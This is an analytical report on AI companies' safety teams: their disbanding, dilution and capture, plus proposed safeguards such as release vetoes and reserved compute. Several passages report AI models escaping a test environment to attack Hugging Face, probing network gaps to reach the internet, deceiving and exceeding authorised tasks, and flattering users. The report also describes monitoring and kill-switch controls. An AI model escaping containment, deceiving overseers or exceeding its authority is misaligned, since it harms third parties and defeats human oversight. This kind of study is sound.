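The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was distributing his staff among other teams. Brundage thought that no leading AI company was ready for AGI. But in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he also left to work on problems that affect the whole industry, publish more freely and be more independent. He still called OpenAI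 "an exciting place for many kinds of work".

Accounts of the third team's role differ. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, adds that the team checked whether OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Gizmodo and The Next Web, however, treat the team as the successor to Superalignment, which would make its closure a much bigger loss. None of these accounts describes any technical safety research by the team, so OpenAI probably lost some internal scrutiny and little research.

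| Team | Closed | Its leaders | Its staff or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Resigned | Went to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Resigned | Went to other teams, with the economists moving to a new chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Became "chief futurist", then left in July 2026 | Went to other teams |
| Preparedness (disputed) | July 2026 | Moved to work on self-improving AI | Went to separate leaders for each type of risk |

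The first two teams ended when their leaders resigned. This suggests that each team depended on the standing of one or two people, and that OpenAI did not see the teams as permanent functions whose leaders should be replaced.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Obsolete recounts that the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and became what he called "an intern" on a team that applies AI to healthcare. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams and put a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of decisions about it. The committee's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July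 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

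OpenAI then disputed the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, which had also said that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects. OpenAI and the newspaper describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether it still counts as a team.

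The arrangement could miss risks that span more than one subject. Suppose a model learns to break into a laboratory's computers and copy instructions for growing a virus. The cybersecurity leader might rate the break-in as moderate, and the biology leader might assume that the instructions were out of reach. Someone has to combine the two findings to see the full risk. The Next Web raised the concern that no single team now had a view of all the risks, though OpenAI's reply at least names the person who should. NASA's Shuttle Program had a similar weakness when it required its contractor to analyse hazards only within each subsystem.

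The timing also drew criticism. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Closing a catastrophic-risk team so soon afterwards looks reckless, though the change may not have been a response to the attack. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work in April 2025, so it may have been returning to an older arrangement.

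### Does integration give safety staff more influence?

In July 2026, before the Preparedness report, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left the company, and Jain took over as interim head. According to the memo that The Next Web quotes, chief research officer Mark Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the later changes in similar terms, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". When Facebook broke up its civic integrity group, it also said it was spreading the team's lessons through the company.

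The argument has some force. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was nearly ready to launch by the time testers had doubts about it. A safety researcher working with the training team could have questioned the model's rewards much earlier. Warnings can also become easy to file and ignore when safety is a separate team. According to Gizmodo, Glaese already led OpenAI's alignment work, so the company gave safety to someone with a background in it.

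Critics answer that a team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Having safety staff present is not enough, since NASA's attended the meetings about *Columbia* and said almost nothing. Naval Reactors integrated safety with engineering successfully, but its director serves for eight years, while OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three heads in under three years.

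Chen's claim would be easier to believe if OpenAI published examples of safety staff changing training plans before a model was finished. The launch that safety staff stopped two months after the merger is also evidence for it.

### Google and the "sensitive topics" review

Capture is harder to detect than the closure of a team. The clearest sign would be an employer softening or withholding its staff's findings to protect its image. The best-documented dispute of this kind happened at Google, though it concerned AI ethics research rather than catastrophic risk.

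Google introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" in 2020. Reuters, which obtained internal documents that December, reported that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems, the kind of software that chooses videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The researchers removed their references to Google's products.

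Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, clashed with Google over a different paper. Gebru and her co-authors warned that large language models use a lot of energy and reproduce the prejudices in their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected, set conditions for staying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. On 2 December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

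Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, accusing her of moving confidential files outside the company. That month it also promised to change how it reviewed research. The paper came out in March, after passing peer review.

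Dean's criticisms could have justified asking for a revision. Removing the names of Google's staff would not have fixed missing references, but it would have distanced the company from the paper, so concern for reputation explains that demand better. The instruction about tone is even closer to capture, because researchers were told how their conclusions should sound.

### Economic research at OpenAI

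When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, the team's economists moved under the company's first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. A year later that group was in a dispute about publishing. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and, in a farewell message, described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one colleague had also left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing bad news, such as job losses, and preferred good news, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

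Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for handling political damage. An economist who forecast heavy job losses would therefore be sending that forecast to the executive with the most reason to worry about bad press.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded the economists' work since hiring Chatterji and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant that the company should help solve the problems it finds. That would be a good reason to add a proposal to a gloomy paper, but not to withhold the paper.

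These accounts all rest on one investigation by Wired, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a study that OpenAI blocked. Brundage's complaint is independent, since he made it in public a year earlier. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. But he also thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company, and had helped write OpenAI's own.

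OpenAI has published some very unwelcome information. It described the Hugging Face attack at Black Hat, a security conference, and regulators and reporters learned much of what they know from that account. But Hugging Face also knew about the attack, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep it secret for long. A company can more easily withhold a forecast of job losses, which outsiders may not know exists.

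### Anthropic's societal impacts team

Anthropic has a societal impacts team whose stated job is to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicise. The team, led by Deep Ganguli, had nine people in December 2025, according to an article in The Verge that beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reproduces in part. The article found no direct equivalent at OpenAI or Meta.

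The team has published research that reflects badly on Anthropic's products, including work on how Claude affects people's reasoning and relationships. According to Anthropic, it has also interviewed nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, and given some outside researchers access to aggregate data on how people use Claude. This access gives people outside Anthropic a chance to notice problems, although a pilot with aggregate data would not let them check everything.

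In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, together with its economists and its Frontier Red Team. The institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic's announcement promised that the institute would report "candidly" on what it learned. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, runs the institute, and a different executive runs Public Policy. This keeps the researchers apart from the staff who lobby governments and avoids the reporting line that Gizmodo criticised at OpenAI.

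The institute's agenda, published in May, goes further by committing to publish the institute's findings (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also expects the work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose. But the agenda doesn't give researchers a right to publish when an executive objects, and it leaves open who would settle such a dispute. Clark is a founder of the company that an unfavourable paper could embarrass, and outsiders would not see a paper he held back.

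Ganguli argues for honesty on moral grounds and also because it builds trust with the public and policymakers. So far the two reasons have not conflicted. Publishing a study of chatbots that flatter users can make Anthropic look responsible. A finding that could lose Anthropic a large customer, or show that a model on sale was dangerous, would test the team's freedom much better.

### Staff time, computing power and access to leaders

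To detect dilution, we would compare a safety team's hours, computing power and meetings before and after it took on other duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish these figures, so the public evidence is indirect.

Staff counts are the easiest to find. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, roughly estimates the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three. The estimate doesn't define a safety job, and a single count can't show a trend. Comparing the 200 with Kokotajlo's earlier count of 16 at OpenAI doesn't show growth either, because he counted only people working on AGI.

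Hiring at Anthropic offers some evidence against dilution. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 open jobs there in July 2026 for people to prevent serious misuse. They included an analyst job covering radiological and nuclear harms, and posts on explosives, financial scams and cybercrime. If the company fills these posts, the person who watches for nuclear misuse won't also have to cover scams.

Dilution is more likely at the Anthropic Institute, which now includes the Frontier Red Team. The institute started with about 30 people, and its agenda lists 35 topics, including surveillance, what people should study, and how to give people purpose if paid work matters less. But only six of the topics come under "threats and resilience", and Anthropic expects many of those six to guide the red team, so its members may never have to work on the rest.

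Computing power matters as much as staff, because researchers need it to train and test models. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the only case in which a company made a specific public promise to a safety team and outsiders learned what happened to it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company added chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 20,600 chips. By 2025 the same number would have been 1.2% of the total, and the team would have been using them to study models trained with far more.

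Outsiders cannot make the same calculation for safety work today. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, estimated at $9.7 billion, separated computing for research and development from other computing but had no figure for safety. A single experiment may also serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a company can use a test of whether a model writes secure code to assess both its risks and its sales prospects.

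Access to leaders is even harder to trace. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety job at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until September 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune. Both accounts suggest that safety staff got their way when a senior person took their side. Neither account covers how often Jain now sees Sam Altman, the chief executive.

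There is better evidence that safety staff have lacked time. People familiar with the launch told Fortune that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut testing of new models from months to days. A spokesperson said this description was not "very fair". In these reports, the launch date shortened the tests, and nobody claimed that the testers were busy with other duties.

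### A shelved model and two pauses

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jain said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

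OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a research model had gained limited internet access, and announces new review rules.

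OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive in July, and in September their tests stopped a launch. This is the strongest evidence against the view that they have lost their influence. If the company had treated the tests as a formality, it could have called the results acceptable, particularly with rivals releasing new models and investors waiting for it to list on the stock market.

The decisions also served OpenAI's reputation. Its models had attacked another company that summer, and a deceptive new model could have caused another scandal within days of its release. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As with Facebook's action against QAnon, fear of blame and concern about harm both favoured the decisions. It would be more telling if OpenAI held back a profitable model because of a fault users were unlikely to notice.

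Outside assessments are mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it used a wider set of tests and worked with outside testers. The index also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI can do more testing than before while promising less about how it will act on the results. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

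### What employees feared in November 2026

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

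OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. This last point is a good one, because a model can attack other computers from inside a company, as OpenAI's did.

The report doesn't give a number for "many", and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may be the most worried. Their fears also don't show that safety teams have weakened, since employees could have the same fears at a company where the safety staff were as strong as ever but the models had become harder to control. It may even be a good sign that employees feel able to argue about stopping.

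Four days later, Fortune published *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), in which three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters in November. A spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

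If these accounts are right, Anthropic has been diluted in a way that doesn't require anyone's duties to change. Suppose 150 of a company's first 200 employees joined mainly because they feared AI. The company then hires 4,800 more people, of whom 480 share that fear. The number of worried employees has more than quadrupled to 630, but their share has fallen from 75% to under 13%. The safety team could have the same work and more people, and still find it harder to win arguments in meetings.

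### Commercial pressure or mission creep?

Mission creep explains little of OpenAI's record. Superalignment had one task, and nobody has reported that managers gave it others. Preparedness also had a narrow remit, which OpenAI made narrower in 2025 by removing persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. A team can therefore lose its leader or computing power, or be disbanded, without any mission creep.

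OpenAI's work on mental health and teenagers grew mainly after the GPT-4o update and the lawsuits of 2025. OpenAI had already disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, so this work can't have displaced them. It may have taken time from other safety staff since then, but there are no public figures on this.

Commercial pressure fits more of the evidence. In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up. TechBriefly (2026) reports that researchers who weren't working on language models then had requests for resources refused or reduced, though Chen insisted that OpenAI was still committed to long-term research. Altman also told staff to cut back on "side quests", according to The Next Web. Narrowing the company's work in this way is close to the opposite of mission creep, and it may lead the company to treat a safety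 team as something to cut.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement. For years its tax filings had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the clause about money. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reads this as an explicit sign that profit now comes before safety. The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new wording closely follows the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, when it was still a non-profit with no product like ChatGPT.

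Anthropic has faced similar pressure since it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the industry writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it mentions these risks only briefly and plays down how much the company would pay for safety. A prospectus is a legal document written to sell shares, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic wants investors to hear than of how its safety teams spend their time.

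Some of OpenAI's departures may have nothing to do with safety. Its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left in the same week of August 2026 as its head of ethics. One person told Axios that the company was finally clearing out leaders who had underperformed. If OpenAI is replacing executives in every department, the loss of a head of safety is less suspicious. Losing a leader still does more damage to a team that has to say no to powerful colleagues, because a new or interim head has had less time to earn their trust.

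Lack of authority made the commercial pressure harder to resist. Leike could not secure the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, and Brundage could not publish everything he wanted to. The tests on GPT-6.1 Astra did change what OpenAI did, because the company was willing to act on a bad result. Superalignment needed someone with the authority to make OpenAI provide the computing power, and a shorter list of duties would not have helped it.

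## What can keep a safety team on its main task?

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but nobody outside the company could check or enforce the promise. A safeguard for a safety team's main task has to hold even when it is inconvenient, such as in the week before a launch. The histories so far suggest several such safeguards, each of which can fail in a different way.

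### A written scope

The simplest safeguard is a document that lists the harms a team must prevent and the tasks it must do, and names the people who may change the list. Anyone who wants to add a duty then has to ask those people, and there is a record of who decided and when. SUBSAFE's steering group works this way, and the programme kept its purpose through many changes to its rules.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists four severe risks, and seven officers or groups, including the general counsel and the head of Preparedness, may propose changes to it. OpenAI says its legal department runs the process, a board committee sees important changes "for oversight", and the company publishes those changes with its reasons within 30 days. But the framework doesn't name a final decision-maker, so an employee who objected to a change wouldn't know whom to persuade.

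Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of responsible scaling officer, which went in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also chief science officer. He therefore helped to lead the research that produced the models whose limits he was guarding. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead relies on committees, including an AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

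These policies set rules for models but barely cover how safety staff spend their time. A company could keep the same four severe risks on its list for years while half the people assigned to them spent their time answering journalists' questions. A team's scope therefore has to list tasks as well as harms. The scope also fails if the person in charge of it approves every request or refuses to add any new hazard.

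### One task out for each task in

Under this rule, a manager who gives a team a new duty must either supply the staff for it or remove a duty of similar size. Safety clutter supports the rule, since it grows when managers add checks after accidents and seldom remove any.

No leading AI company appears to have published a rule like this, though their safety staff are taking on more work. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI added safety reviews, began monitoring every internal use in which a model has tools, and began using its strongest models to test its containment continually. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on these measures, doesn't mention any older task that will end. Each new check may be worth doing, but time spent on reviews can't be spent designing tests.

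A team under pressure may drop the wrong task, because an executive will quickly complain about a late reply, but nobody outside the team will notice if it postpones a test for a rare danger. The team's leader should therefore choose which task to pause, and wait a few months before ending it permanently.

### Reserved staff and computing power

A company can reserve staff and computing power for work on severe hazards, publish the amounts each quarter and have an outside auditor confirm them. The computing power should be a share of the company's current capacity, unlike what OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. NASA's experience is also a reason not to fund safety staff through the programme they are checking.

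The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it doesn't set amounts.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires during development at 20%. The figure matches the old Superalignment promise, but the two are quite different. Monitoring is a running cost of training a model, and safety researchers can't spend it on their own experiments.

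A company could easily blur this difference. Suppose it reserves 10% of its computing power for safety and its monitors use 7%, leaving 3% for researchers who want to study deception. If the monitors come to use all 10%, the researchers have nothing, but the company can still truthfully report that it kept its promise. Staff numbers can mislead in the same way if a company counts content moderators along with the people who study loss of control.

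### A separate owner for press and reputation

Power's account of auditors suggests that people who have to manage blame start to treat blame as the main danger. A company can give the job of managing blame to a communications office with its own manager. The office may ask the safety team for facts and check that a statement is accurate, but it may not edit test results or choose which tests to run. A Facebook employee asked for a similar "firewall" in 2020.

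Anthropic keeps the researchers in its institute apart from its public policy staff. OpenAI lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it, according to 日本時事新聞. This is better than letting the press office decide, but the group consists of OpenAI leaders, who have their own reasons to avoid embarrassment.

The work tends to come back to the safety team, because reporters ask technical questions that only safety staff can answer, and a worried chief executive will go straight to whoever knows the answer. Giving one person half a day a week for such questions would at least show how much time they take.

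### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who take a risk and also manage it, such as a bank's loan officers. The second is specialists who support and challenge them, such as the risk department that sets lending limits. The third is internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board.

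Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, works out who would do each job in an AI company.

| Line | Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research |
| Second | Advise, monitor and challenge the first line | Risk management, legal and compliance staff |
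| Third | Assess the other two independently | Internal auditors, who report to the board |

Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving technical safety teams the second-line role, even though they might seem natural candidates. In his view, these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. His advice is also useful for avoiding mission creep, because maintaining the company's risk register would add a second job to an alignment researcher's work.

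Large technology companies already had risk departments when Schuett wrote, but these dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. He suggests expanding their duties to cover harm to society, partly because a new team could blur who is responsible. Expanding their duties this way might lead to capture, since the departments would judge public harm with habits learned from protecting the company.

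The third line exists mainly for the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company. He found no sign that medium-sized laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model, and noted that they usually had no internal audit team.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisation used it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and it didn't prevent past financial scandals. Critics say that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really responsible. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. BP's auditors, for example, saw management systems but missed the state of the plant. The model is a sensible way to find hazards that nobody is responsible for, but there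 is little evidence for copying all of it.

### The power to stop a release

A safety team with direct access to the board can take a disagreement past the chief executive. If a release also needs the team's consent, managers have to answer its objections. SUBSAFE gives three separate groups a veto over certification, whereas NASA's safety staff had no comparable power over the shuttle.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards and the company's leaders could reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, is above them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could require safeguards, up to and including halting a release.

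OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Staff first train and test it in a sealed environment. They then use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Finally, the public gets access. The model and its safeguards must pass through a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't describe this as compulsory.

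OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no off switch, and output stops if the Control Room fails.

How quickly a job stops depends on how soon someone gives the order, as well as on the speed of the switch. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. A 35-second switch would have shortened the delay only if someone had been ready to give the order.

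OpenAI is also developing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September paper, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

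A safety case shifts the burden of proof. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers had to show a danger before managers would request pictures. With a safety case, the managers would have had to show that the shuttle could land safely.

But people can write a safety case for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though its makers had completed a safety case for it. The official review found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An AI company could do the same with a model it has already spent several months training. A reviewer who had no part in the training, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, would be more likely to notice this.

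### Separate measures for severe hazards

BP's refineries show why a company needs a separate measure for each severe hazard. Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 tests on a model, of which 9,980 check whether it is polite and 20 check whether it will break out of a sealed environment. The model could break out in half of the 20 escape tests and still get an overall score of 99.9% if it passed all the others.

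OpenAI's governance framework comes closer to what BP lacked. Most of its severe risks have separate tiers, so good results on one can't cancel out bad results on another. OpenAI also treats a single test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later get more out of the model with better tools. Times like those from the September incident are also useful because they measure whether a safeguard worked.

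Hazards that lack a good measure, such as harmful manipulation, may get less attention. A measure can also miss the behaviour it is meant to catch. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, is examining this problem at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

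### The right to publish unwelcome findings

This right works best if the company sets the terms before anyone knows the result. For example, findings could come out after a fixed delay, the company could remove dangerous details but not criticism, and someone outside management could settle disputes. Google's researchers had no such terms in 2020, when managers asked them to change the tone of papers they had already written.

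Outside assessors at OpenAI have some of these rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover publication, disputes and conversations with employees. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its work.

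Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. The public at least knows that a vague result might be due to limited access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

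Publishing is also a limited safeguard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Employees have less protection. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to do an independent audit. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had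 given her for recruiting.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*) and that it hadn't fired the researchers for raising safety concerns. It hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three addressed their reply to the board's safety committee, among others, and warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak. This could happen even if every firing was justified, because employees who don't know what they may say will say much less than they're allowed to. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor would help both sides.

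### What the law fixes in place

A company can change its own policies, but it needs a legislature or regulator to change its legal duties. Two sets of rules now name severe AI risks. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with its AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, became law that September.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
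|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Expert help with such weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
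| Status | The Act's duties began in August 2025, and its timetable allows fines from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". It also protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover publishing a critical paper.

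The law can keep a risk on a company's list, as the EU code did with harmful manipulation after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework. TensorFeed, a technology site, argues that a company can edit a voluntary framework the night before a launch, while a framework tied to a statute is harder to abandon quietly. But neither set of rules sets how many people must work on each risk, so they do more to keep a risk in the company's remit than in a particular team's.

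Compliance with the legal duty may also become a paperwork exercise. OpenAI (2026) says that the voluntary framework it keeps alongside its compliance document remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. This leaves the company free to do more than the law requires, but also to weaken those extra practices without changing its compliance document.

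OpenAI's legal department determines which updates the compliance document needs. Lawyers are qualified to judge whether the document satisfies the law, but not whether a test would catch a dangerous model. To guard against symbolic compliance, a regulator could ask a company for one decision that changed because of a risk assessment, such as a delayed launch or a retrained model. A company that had only filed the assessment would have no easy answer.

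### Auditing the invented team

The hypothetical safety team of 20 began with 16 people working on severe hazards, but eight of them have since moved to new duties. Three now answer press and executive queries, three handle disputes over content, and two work on user wellbeing. An audit of the team's remit would first review a few weeks of calendars, because job descriptions may be out of date, and then apply the four questions for justified growth to each duty.

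| Duty | People before the audit | Decision | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hazards | 8 | Keep | 14 |
| Press and executive queries | 3 | Move to the communications office | 0 |
| Content disputes | 3 | Move to the content policy team | 0 |
| User wellbeing | 2 | Keep for now | 2 |
| Other original work | 4 | Keep | 4 |

Press queries fail the first question because a delayed reply to a reporter hurts nobody. Content disputes may involve harm, but the content policy team is better at settling them. The two people working on wellbeing study why the model flatters users, which is close to the team's other research, so they can stay until the company has a separate wellbeing team.

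The number of people working on severe hazards rises from eight to 14 only if the other six stay on the safety team when their current duties are transferred. If they move with those duties to the communications and content teams, the number stays at eight. To keep them, the company must hire or find six other people for the transferred work, or accept that some of it won't get done.

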